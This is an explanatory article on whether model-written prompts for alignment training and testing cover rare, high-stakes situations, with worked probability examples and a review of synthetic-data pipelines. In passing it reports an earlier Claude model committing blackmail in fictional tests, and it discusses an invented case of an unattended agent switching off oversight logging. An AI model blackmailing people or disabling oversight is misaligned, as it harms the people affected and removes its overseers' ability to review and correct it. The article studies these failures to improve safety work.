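# Do model-written prompts cover the rare situations where aligned behaviour matters most?

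## What it means for prompts to cover a rare, high-stakes situation

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it with a completion, or response. In a chat product, the prompt includes the user's latest question, the earlier turns, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any documents the user attached and, where the model works as an agent, descriptions of the software tools it may call. A prompt therefore places the model in a situation, such as one where a nurse asks about a dose, or one where an agent has the password to a payroll system and nobody reviews its actions.

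After training a model on a vast body of text, developers put it through further stages. Alignment training consists of the stages that aim to make the model behave as the developer's written principles require. It uses prompts in two main ways. In supervised training, each prompt is paired with a response for the model to imitate, and the training algorithm makes that response more probable after that prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system (often another model) grades them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. One set of prompts can serve both methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of safety training at the AI company Anthropic, reports that the same prompts had similar effects under either one. Both methods correct the model's behaviour only on the prompts in the set, so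 its behaviour on other prompts depends on how far it generalises what it learned.

Many of these prompts are synthetic, which means that a language model wrote them. One reason is cost. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, Lambert (2025) says that a single human judgement of a model's responses costs about $1 or more, while the same judgement from a model costs under one cent. Those prices are for grading, not for writing prompts, but they suggest the scale of the saving. For rare situations, the more important reason is that few real examples exist to collect, whereas a developer can ask a model for the situation it wants. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) prompted a model for one high-stakes and one low-stakes situation about the environment, with teachers and students present and permanent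 harm at stake. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic has its model Claude construct many kinds of training data from the document that sets out the company's principles.

### Three meanings of "coverage"

People use "coverage" for three properties of a set of prompts, and a set can have one without the others. At least one prompt may place the model in the situation. The set may contain the situation often enough to teach the right behaviour or test for the wrong one. Or the situation may be as common in the set as in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) list insufficient coverage and unrepresentative prompts as separate faults of the usual safety tests.

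A set of prompts that matches real usage can contain too few rare cases to test how a model handles them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A representative sample of 10,000 messages would include about five of the former and one of the latter. OpenAI's own test sets contain more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. Collecting 1,000 examples by representative sampling would have required roughly 2 million messages for suicide and 10 million for psychosis and mania. The updated model met OpenAI's standard in 91% of the difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, but because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often the model fails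 real users.

How many prompts are enough depends on what they are for. For training, Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured the need for activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to flag, for example, a high-stakes conversation. Checkervarty trained probes for three concepts on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations and used each learning curve to find how many examples produced half of the eventual improvement. For a given kind of conversation, the median was 7 to 11 examples of that kind, whichever concept the probe was learning. The concepts differed in how much a probe could learn from other kinds of conversation. With the target kind removed from the training set, probes for high-stakes situations still achieved 95% of the improvement that the full set gave, while probes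 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction achieved about two thirds.

A probe only learns to sort conversations into two classes, so "7 to 11" is not an estimate of how many prompts it takes to teach a model to act well. The finding about substitution seems more likely to hold beyond probes: leaving out a kind of situation may harm the results very little or a great deal, and the number of prompts doesn't predict which.

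For testing, the number of prompts needed depends on the failure rate, the probability that the model misbehaves on a prompt from the situation in question. If the model fails 2% of the time, a single test prompt has a 98% chance of showing good behaviour. A tester needs about 150 independent prompts from that situation for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### How a rare situation can dominate expected harm

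A tail case is a situation that is rare in deployment and in which bad behaviour would do great harm. Whether it deserves more attention than common situations depends on three quantities, which combine into the expected harm of an average conversation:

expected harm = Σ over situations of (frequency × failure rate × harm per failure)

Frequency here means the situation's share of conversations in deployment. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary model with three kinds of use. All the numbers are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary units.

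| Situation | Frequency | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with routine code | 90% | 1% | 1 | 0.009 |
| Medical questions | just under 10% | 2% | 10 | 0.020 |
| Agent with control of a hospital's servers and no oversight | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 100,000 | 0.200 |

The unsupervised agent accounts for about 87% of the expected harm but only about one in 5,500 failures. Suppose the developer can halve the failure rate in one situation. Halving it for routine code removes about 41% of all failures but only 2% of the harm, while halving it for the unsupervised agent removes about 44% of the harm but barely changes the model's average failure rate of about 1.1%. A developer who relies on that average would therefore choose to improve routine code and would prevent far less harm.

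A situation doesn't deserve coverage just because it is rare, though. If the harm per failure in the last row were 1,000 instead of 100,000, that row's contribution would fall to 0.002, below those of the other two rows. The argument for covering rare, high-stakes situations depends on the harm per failure, which nobody can estimate precisely, and on the failure rate, which is unknown until someone writes prompts for the situation and runs them.

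### The chance of missing it altogether

Suppose a tester draws conversations at random from real use, each independently of the rest, and a situation has frequency p. One draw misses the situation with probability 1 − p. All n draws miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

which for small p is close to e^(−np), so that only the product of p and n matters. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. By the formula, 1,000 random draws have an even chance of missing a situation that makes up 1 conversation in 1,400, and will more often than not miss anything rarer.

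Larger samples catch rarer situations, but they can still miss some that will occur in deployment. If a situation occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million random draws will miss it with probability (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 90%. Yet it will occur about 100 times in a billion deployment conversations. The tester would need about 30 million draws to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

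OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses the same rates to describe the limits of a method that replays past conversations with a new model. OpenAI does not expect the method, as tried so far, to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still uses targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) for rarer ones. Its example is a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If instead the situation occurs once in 10 million conversations and the model misbehaves in a fifth of those cases, the failure occurs once in 50 million. A random sample of a million conversations would then miss the failure 98% of the time, but a billion conversations would still produce about 20 failures.

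Synthetic prompts are not drawn from deployment, so p is replaced by the frequency with which the generator, meaning the language model that writes the prompts together with its instructions, produces the situation. If the developer thought to ask for a situation, that frequency can be thousands of times the real one, and a few hundred prompts are plenty. If the generator never produces the situation, the frequency is zero, and the chance of missing it, (1 − 0)^n, is 1 however large n is. Williams and colleagues point out that sampling from real traffic largely turns coverage into a question of sample size and of whether the tester can recognise misbehaviour on sight. With a generator, adding prompts does not ensure coverage, and ten million synthetic prompts may contain fewer kinds of situation than ten thousand real ones.

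### Coverage criteria in software testing

Software engineers met a similar difficulty long before language models. A tester wants to know whether a set of tests will find enough of a program's faults, but as Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, explain, the only obvious way to answer is to have a list of all the faults, and anyone with that list has no need to test. Testers therefore count something they can list. A coverage criterion is a rule that says which things a set of tests must exercise, and so yields a percentage covered. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of its branches, the alternative paths at each decision, that the tests take. A short function in the programming language Python shows the difference:

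```
def next_step(reviewer_present):
    if reviewer_present:
        step = "ask for approval"
    return step
```

One test, `next_step(True)`, runs every line, so statement coverage is 100%. But the test tries only one of the two outcomes of the decision in the second line, so branch coverage is 50%. The fault is in the other outcome. When no reviewer is present, the program skips the third line, so `step` never receives a value and the last line crashes. The manual for Coverage.py, a tool that computes these percentages, uses a function with the same structure in *Branch coverage measurement*.

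Groce and colleagues note that such measures have the advantage of working even when every test passes. Testers need them most then, because a clean result may mean either that the program is sound or that the tests are weak. The developer of a well-behaved model is in the same position. US aviation authorities require a stricter form of branch coverage before they approve airborne software. Even full coverage does not prove a program correct, though, and researchers disagree about how well coverage predicts how many faults tests find.

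Code coverage is measured against the statements and branches in the program, but there is no ready-made list of the situations a model may meet. Somebody has to write one, and the coverage percentage is only as meaningful as that list. A set of prompts can score 100% against a list that leaves out situations where a model acts as an agent without supervision.

The list also needs weights, or a decision to do without them. Ordinary coverage counts every item once, however rarely users reach it. A rival tradition tests by operational profile, a description of how often users perform each operation. Musa (1993) explains that if a deadline cuts testing short, this approach ensures the most-used operations will have received the most testing. The rare ones will therefore have received the least. *An assessment of operational coverage* (Miranda and Bertolino, 2017) calls this a good strategy "when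 safety is not an issue" and proposes a compromise, which sorts the parts of a program into high, medium and low use and weights them 9, 3 and 1. Under those weights, tests that exercise every high-use and medium-use part but no low-use part score 92%. That scoring is sensible for predicting everyday reliability but close to useless for measuring whether prompts reach tail cases, because the tail cases are in the missing 8%. Weights for the expected-harm sum would have to reflect harm as well as frequency.

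### Gaps in tests and gaps in training

Test prompts, like software tests, examine an existing system without changing it. If a test set lacks a situation, the model behaves in that situation exactly as it would have anyway, but the developer does not find out how. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff observed new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The existing pre-release tests had not captured these failures. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. Kutasov and colleagues likewise concede that Anthropic's tests cannot rule out situations where Claude would take harmful action on its own.

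Training prompts shape how a model behaves, so a gap in them may cause a failure. Kutasov and colleagues hold such a gap largely responsible for the blackmail that an earlier Claude model committed in fictional test scenarios. A gap does not always cause a failure, because a model can behave well in situations that its training never included. Developers depend on this, since nobody can list and train on every situation. The risk from a training gap therefore depends on how far the training carries over to new situations. A model may also behave well in a situation that was never tested, but the developer has no observation there to confirm it.

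If a developer uses the same generator to write both training and test prompts, situations that the generator rarely produces will tend to be missing from both sets. The model then receives no correction in those situations, and the tests miss any failures there.

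## How language models write prompts for alignment training

Developers have given the models that write prompts examples to imitate, lists of topics or a description of the behaviour they fear. One well-known method gives the model nothing. What the model is given largely determines which situations it can produce, and so which rare cases it is likely to miss.

### Seed examples and empty templates

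Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began *Self-Instruct* with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, their program gave the language model GPT-3 eight example tasks from a growing pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had it write more. A new task joined the pool if its wording did not overlap too much with any task already there. This produced more than 52,000 instructions. The overlap check removes near-copies but doesn't steer the model towards any particular situation, so a rare one appears only if the examples or the model's tendencies happen to produce it. Wang and colleagues suspected that the method would help most with tasks common in GPT-3's training text, and warned that it might be brittle for uncommon ones.

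*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) added a planning step to widen the range of adversarial instructions. The model first proposed topics, then wrote instructions for each one after duplicates were removed.

Another method used neither examples nor topics. Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker opens each user turn. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-3-Instruct models only that marker, and the models continued with a plausible user message. Repeating this produced 4 million instructions. In the million conversations from the larger model, more than half of the tasks were requests for information. A safety classifier assigned 0.004% of these conversations, or about 40, to its category for suicide and self-harm. That is very few, although the classifier detects unsafe content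 and so would not count every message from someone in distress.

Xu and colleagues suggest filtering out the harmful items, which make up less than 1% of Magpie's data. That is sensible for a general-purpose dataset, but it could remove some of the few high-stakes conversations. Magpie also uses no system prompt by default, so its prompts give the model a job with particular powers and duties only if the user's message happens to describe one.

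### The fan-out structure

In more recent pipelines, the generator plans in stages before it writes. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which developers start from one document, such as a statement of the values a model should have, split it into separate facts or values, and generate many texts about each in different formats and framings. The practice extends beyond Anthropic. The Alignment Forum post *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports training Google's Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and then on synthetic chats that demonstrated them.

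Kutasov and colleagues set out Anthropic's version layer by layer. They call it a fan-out, because a short list of categories branches into subcategories and then into individual texts. Their worked example produces material for synthetic document training, which means further training on model-written articles, stories and reports instead of on conversations, but they say that the same structure also works for conversations. It runs as follows:

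1. A preamble, which the pipeline repeats at every layer, describes the purpose of the dataset. Here it asks for realistic documents from a world in which Anthropic has published a constitution for its models. Some should be critical of the constitution, and none should be "too outlandish or fantastical".
2. Claude lists about 100 types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
3. Claude splits each type into subtypes, several thousand in all. One is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.
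4. Claude drafts several documents of the same subtype in one context, where it can see the earlier ones while it writes the later ones. This makes variety more likely.
5. A new instance of Claude checks each draft against the constitution and rewrites it.
6. A scoring step filters out documents that are inconsistent with the constitution.

The first list matters most for coverage because every text derives from it. Suppose the list has a 20% chance of including at least one type under which a certain situation would come up. The chance of missing that situation is then at least 80%, however many texts the later layers produce. Generating new lists helps more than producing more texts from the same one. With ten independent lists, the chance that none includes such a type falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%.

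The types in this example are kinds of publication. Using a hundred of them ensures that the texts vary in form, but the AI in those texts could still face the same few dilemmas. To vary the dilemmas, a developer needs branches for different kinds of situation.

### Prompts in which users seek ethical advice

In each conversation in Anthropic's "difficult advice" dataset, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the model for help. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour in tests where the model itself could reach a goal in these ways.

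In the first step of the pipeline, Claude derives a list of relevant principles from the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worries the developer, in this case a model "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests". The choice of behaviour narrows every later step. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, adapted the pipeline for a later Claude model and used the same behaviour. Their principles concentrated on the constitution's material about oversight, honesty and self-interest. Situations in which a model does great harm through carelessness would probably have to enter the training data some other way.

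For each principle, Claude lists types of prompt, then invents scenarios of each type to test the model's commitment to the principle. Anthropic leaves the request for types very open so that Claude can explore. Claude may think of types that the developer would have missed, but there is no independent list to check for omissions. Lowet and Kurzeja used 40 principles, 10 types per principle and 10 scenarios per type, for a total of 4,000 scenarios. A rare type was therefore included only if it was among the ten that the generator proposed for some principle.

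Claude then turns each scenario into a system prompt and a user message, unless it refuses. Lowet and Kurzeja lost about 10% of their ethical-advice prompts to refusals at this step, compared with 3% of a set about everyday matters such as cooking and gardening. Refusals therefore seem to remove morally fraught situations more often than harmless ones. For the fictional stories in the same project, they passed refused items, including one that involved a utilitarian calculation about a pathogen, to another Claude model.

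Next, Claude answers the draft prompt, reviews the scenario, prompt and answer together, and rewrites the prompt. Kutasov and colleagues publish guidance they gave Claude for making prompts more varied, which shows the problems they had to correct. Many system prompts began with "You are". Some described the model as having tools or information that it plainly lacked, and the model rejected the premise. User messages were often too long and too well organised, gave more background than a person would, and opened with "Hi there" or the user's name. In the document pipeline, the drafting instructions ban seven names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily.

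Lowet and Kurzeja followed the same guidance, yet 33.6% of their system prompts opened with the label "Deployment context:". They traced the label to a phrase in their template, reworded that phrase and removed most of the affected prompts. Developers can find defects like this by searching the wording of the prompts, but they can't find missing situations that way.

Some corrections may also change the situations the prompts describe. According to the guidance given to Claude, when a model refuses to take part in a scenario, the scenario is generally too extreme or unrealistic, and Claude should make it more believable or openly ask the model to play a role. This is reasonable for the example in the guidance, where the prompt casts the model as president of the United States. But a model may also refuse because it is asked to do something dangerous, and a rewrite that ends the refusal may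 remove the danger.

Filtering comes last. Lowet and Kurzeja kept only ethical-advice conversations that Claude scored at least 8 out of 10 for realism and 9 out of 10 for alignment with the constitution. After refusals, filters and limits on stock phrases, 1,960 of the 4,000 scenarios had produced a usable conversation. It is unclear from that total whether high-stakes scenarios were lost more often than others. A developer could find out by comparing the subjects of the surviving conversations with those of the original scenarios.

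### An invented tail case in the pipeline

Suppose a language model works overnight as an agent, moving a hospital's patient records to new servers. A logging system that lets staff review the agent's actions is slowing the transfer. The agent has the access rights to switch logging off, and nobody is on duty. If it switches logging off and then corrupts the records, patients may receive the wrong doses in the morning, and staff will struggle to trace the error. The agent should leave logging on, even though it will miss its deadline.

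The table follows this case through the ethical-advice pipeline, with the realism filter that Lowet and Kurzeja added.

| Step | What could happen to the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving principles | The worry is about a model's own interests, but this agent only has a deadline to meet. The case survives if Claude derives a principle about respecting oversight. | Possibly never listed |
| Listing types | Claude proposes ten types, all about employees or managers who are tempted to skip an approval. None involves an unattended agent. | Never listed |
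| Inventing a scenario | The dataset requires a user who wants advice, so the case becomes an IT manager asking whether an agent may pause logging. | Made mild |
| Rewriting the prompt | To make the message sound natural, Claude cuts background details, including the fact that nobody is on duty. | Made mild |
| Filtering | Claude gives the conversation 7 out of 10 for realism because a hospital seems unlikely to leave such a job unattended. | Removed as unrealistic |

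Most of these losses happen by chance, but the change at the scenario step results from the dataset's design. Once a manager is asking for advice, a person reads the model's answer and makes the decision. The original case was dangerous because the model could act without supervision, and it no longer can.

The stakes may also fall. Kutasov and colleagues describe the target as a "moderately high stakes" problem and give a copyright dispute as an example. The stakes are higher in a conversation they chose at random, where a security architect for a regional power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to disrupt the network without human approval. The pipeline can evidently produce conversations about critical infrastructure, although the model only gives advice in this one.

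Anthropic also generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which the model itself is the agent and could achieve its goal by acting unethically. It trained only two production models on them, because the scenarios closely resembled its tests and training on them was likely to fix the symptom but not the underlying problem.

A developer can recover cases that the filter removed by reading the rejected conversations, but cases that Claude never listed leave no record. A softened case may be the most misleading, because it stays in the dataset under labels such as "hospital" and "oversight", and a developer could wrongly conclude that the dataset covers the situation it replaced.

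### Fixed lists and documented harms

Developers can also write the main lists themselves. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, and 12 domains, such as health and law. They gave the generator a description of one trait and one domain for each conversation, and steered it towards realistic cases with conflicting interests or uncertain facts. In one conversation about planning for risks in engineering, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. The change requires a firmware update, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job.

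Fifteen traits and twelve domains give 180 combinations, and a developer can check that each one has prompts. Other features of the situation, such as whether anyone is supervising the model, depend on what the generator writes unless a description mentions them.

The pipeline in *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026), developed at Google, draws on experts and published research to write prompts for testing models, not for training them. For a subject such as self-harm, a language model proposes categories and topics, which experts review and refine. Experts disagreed much more about the third and most detailed level, so Rashid and colleagues trained a model on 2,576 expert-made examples to write it. In a blind review of topics in education and culture, this model's taxonomies were 88% accurate on average, compared with 60% for the model without that training. The pipeline then searches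 for published research on each topic and extracts details such as the countries and social groups affected. The generator uses the topic and these details to write the prompts.

Rashid and colleagues tested the prompts on four leading models. On self-harm, the models gave harmful or risky responses to an average of 16.5% of prompts from the full taxonomy, compared with about 5% of prompts from a generator given only a general instruction and a definition of self-harm. The average was 13.8% for prompts that used only the first two levels of the taxonomy, so most of the difference does not depend on the third level.

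The results for medical advice are harder to interpret. A response counted as a failure if it answered the question without a disclaimer that the model could not give medical advice. Questions about malpractice liability were among the main sources of failure, although a missing medical disclaimer seems less serious there than in a question about treatment. In both subjects, a higher failure rate shows that the prompts were harder for the models, not that they covered more kinds of situation.

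Relying on published research also limits the prompts to harms that someone has already documented. This method could produce a prompt about the unattended hospital agent only after a researcher had written about something similar. Rashid and colleagues add that the search step may invent information.

Even with expert categories, every query about previous self-harm episodes was linked to healthcare professionals, which suggests that none took the point of view of a person with such a history or of a worried parent. The likely reason is that the generator was asked for the three user groups most relevant to each category and the three keywords most related to each topic. Such requests tend to leave out unusual users and concerns.

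## Why rare situations drop out of generated prompts

Language models return to the same few answers even when a request leaves them free to choose. The LessWrong forum post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when a user asks for a random weekday. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found the same tendency in 20,000 stories that four models from different developers wrote in response to bare requests such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. Elias is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in published novels.

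The models did not simply copy these proportions from their training data. The data for one of the four, OLMo 3, is public, and fewer than 4% of the stories in its later training stages contain any of the 11 words. Many of the rest are fan fiction or have adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from such material, but they leave the question open. A subject's share of the training stories poorly predicted its share of the generated ones. Similarly, a situation can be far rarer in generated prompts than in life.

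### How training favours typical text

One explanation concerns training on human ratings, which teaches a model to produce responses that people rate highly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favour familiar text whether or not it is better. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct and computed each response's probability under a base model, which has had only its initial training on text. The more probable response tended to be rated more helpful. Some of this preference may reflect clearer writing, since the pairs were matched only on correctness.

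Zhang and colleagues then work out what such a preference does to a model. They treat the reward for a response as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training maximises this reward but penalises departures from the base model, with a penalty of strength β. Among responses of equal quality, the best solution is

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

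Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes common responses even more likely relative to rare ones. Suppose a base model is 100 times as likely to set a prompt in a staffed office as on an unattended server, and the two prompts are equally good. If γ were 2, the trained model would be 10,000 times as likely to use the office, and a set of 3,000 prompts would probably contain no unattended server.

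Human taste can't be the only cause, because models lose much of their variety before preference training begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They had each version answer the same prompts 16 times and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over 15 tasks.

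| Version | Supervised training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In its supervised stage, Think was trained on the outputs of just two other models, which probably explains its steep early loss of variety. Instruct began from that narrowed model and regained some variety by training on a wider range of sources. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but answered only 50–61% of a set of school maths problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

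Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which are not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

The loss of variety also affected meaning much more than wording. In Think's creative writing, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checks prompts only for repeated phrases, as the overlap filter in *Self-Instruct* does, could therefore see the wording become more varied while the situations become more alike.

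### How small errors compound over a long text

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token, and a sampling rule picks one. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of variety to two faults in these probabilities. Most of the probability falls on a few of the acceptable tokens, and the other acceptable tokens rank far down, mixed in with tokens that would spoil the text.

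The usual adjustments to sampling either let in more bad tokens or exclude acceptable ones. Raising the temperature setting evens out the probabilities, which makes rare acceptable tokens more likely but does the same for bad tokens, which are far more numerous. Cutting off the lowest-ranked tokens removes many acceptable ones along with the bad.

These losses multiply over a text. Suppose a text has m points at which more than one token would be acceptable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the effective number of different valid texts a model writes, divided by the number of valid texts that exist. They assume that acceptable tokens rank first and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If no more than a share ε of the outputs may be invalid, then

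diversity ≤ e^(−m × c(ε))

where c(ε) approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero, so that the limit approaches 1/2^m. The reason is that a model strict enough to avoid nearly all bad tokens puts nearly all its probability on the top one, and so uses at most half of the acceptable choices at each point. With ten such points, it would in effect use about one valid text in 1,000. Many of the unused texts would differ only in phrasing, so the result doesn't translate directly into a number of missing situations.

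But the same multiplication applies to the features of a situation. To produce the unattended hospital agent, the generator has to choose five features: an AI that acts instead of advising, a hospital setting, a night shift, no reviewer, and a logging system that the agent can switch off. If the generator chose each feature half as often as it occurs in life, given the features already chosen, the combination would appear 1/32 as often as it should. If it chose each a tenth as often, the combination would appear 1/100,000 as often as it should.

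An experiment by Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggests that models can produce many of the missing texts. For the first two tokens of each output, the researchers allowed only tokens that a judge model had found acceptable, however low the generating model ranked them. The diversity score was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 for no cutoff. Scores varied widely between cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Larger models were only slightly better than small ones at ranking acceptable tokens first.

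Losses may also build up from one model to the next if developers train new generators on the output of old ones. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a dispute about this. Shumailov and colleagues trained each model entirely on its predecessor's output and found that the tails of the original distribution disappeared. Chance alone can have this effect. A case that makes up 1 in 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000, and if it is absent, the next model has no example to learn from. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid the decline by keeping the original human data and adding synthetic data to it, but Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a 1% synthetic share can cause it. Alignment training is probably a milder case than Shumailov's, because generators still learn first from large amounts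 of human text.

### How much of the tail goes missing

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the loss, because it compares essays by models and people on the same questions. Invited writers had produced 1,039 short essays for 195 *New York Times* debates, and five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, wrote their own. Another model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, its judgements agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

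When the models received only the question, 3.4% of their main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% for the human writers. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended sensible hygiene without obsessing over sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued the same, while others wrote about religious purification, advertising or differences between cultures.

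Kim and colleagues then asked each model for as many essays as the debate had human writers, and told it to vary the claims as widely as possible. A single model recovered 50–55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five together recovered 73.9%. The pooled models recovered 98.1% of the arguments made by several writers but only 67.8% of those made by only one. They were therefore about 17 times as likely to miss an argument made by one writer as an argument made by several.

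Each debate had about five writers, so a "one-off" argument, made by only one of them, could be fairly common among people in general or almost unique. If models miss a third of such arguments, they may well miss a larger share of situations that occur once in 100,000 conversations, but the study can't show how much larger.

The result held in a second collection of 448 longer human essays from 61 *Boston Review* forums, where the pooled models recovered 63.1% of the arguments. It also held in six recent forums chosen to limit the chance that the models had seen the essays in training.

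Kim and colleagues did not test how many of the arguments a second group of human writers would have come up with. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, made that comparison for three other tasks, which were thinking of uses for a rope, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if any response in the comparison sample was close to it in meaning. A second human sample of the same size covered 89% of responses in each task. The models covered 35% of the rope uses, 39% of the word lists and 47% of the fan fiction, and fell furthest behind on the most unusual responses. Yang and colleagues tested only small open models. Their human fan fiction also came from a website and was not written to the prompt the models received, which may account for part of the gap in that task.

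Filtering could make the loss worse. Kim and colleagues gave six automatic evaluators pairs of essays from the same debate, one with a shared argument and one with a unique argument. All six favoured the essay with the shared argument more often than not, although for one evaluator the difference on human essays was not significant. The pipelines described earlier also use models to score and discard items. If those models have the same bias, they will discard unusual situations more often than common ones.

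### Evidence from prompts and questions

These studies measured essays, stories and lists. Direct comparisons of model-written and human-written alignment prompts are hard to find. The nearest comparison is of user stories, which are short statements of what a person needs from software. According to *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025), models covered the basic requirements well but produced a much less diverse set than students did. That pattern would be worrying in alignment prompts, because developers are least likely to forget the basic cases.

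Other comparisons are less one-sided. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to a survey question about drone operators' use of personal data. A typical model-written answer raised four themes and a typical human answer only one, but the model-written answers resembled one another more. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 model-written ones on the same topics and found almost equal variety in meaning but a large difference in style. The assigned topics may explain much of the near-equality in meaning, since essays on different topics differ in meaning whoever writes them. If so, a developer who supplies the topics can keep a generator's output varied across topics, though perhaps not within each one.

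### What the remedies add

Asking one model for several different answers adds new content as well as new wording. When Kim and colleagues did this, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% for human writers. Gemini still missed 45% of the human arguments. Across the five models, only 48–60% of the arguments matched a human one. The unmatched arguments might help a developer looking for situations nobody has considered, but a high variety score does not show that the model has covered the situations people actually meet.

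Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means prompting a model for several responses and the probability of each. The prompt can also request only responses with a probability below, say, 10%. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts. In a test on poems, a model that had just gone through preference training kept about 67% of its base model's diversity with verbalized sampling and 24% without it.

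The prompting method can change the situation a model writes about. When a model received ordinary requests for stories opening with "Without a goodbye," it wrote three about the disappearance of a woman called Elara. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a departing friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses during a dance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on training data. They had models write 1,000 competition maths questions, trained smaller models on them and measured accuracy on standard tests. Average accuracy was 30.6% when questions were requested one at a time, 34.3% when they were requested in lists and 36.1% with basic verbalized sampling. About two thirds of the gain came from asking for several questions at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage for verbalized sampling over a plain request for all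 possible answers. On simple questions with a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. A further difficulty for alignment prompts is that a low stated probability marks a situation as unusual without showing whether it is dangerous.

Adding random words to a prompt has a weaker effect. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, asked models 100 times for lists of ten items, such as Olympic sports, with and without an unrelated word in front of the request. For a typical question, the number of distinct items rose from 18 to 35 with the small model Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meaningless strings of letters also worked on the small model, so the benefit seems to come from disrupting the usual answer rather than from the word's meaning. The method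 adds new items without steering the model towards any particular kind of item.

Giving a model a topic steers what it writes. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of topics from which a model generated short stories. Models trained on the more varied sets predicted real stories better, though never as well as models trained on real stories. New topics brought new kinds of content, but not in realistic proportions, and the more varied sets tended to differ more from the real stories in their overall distribution.

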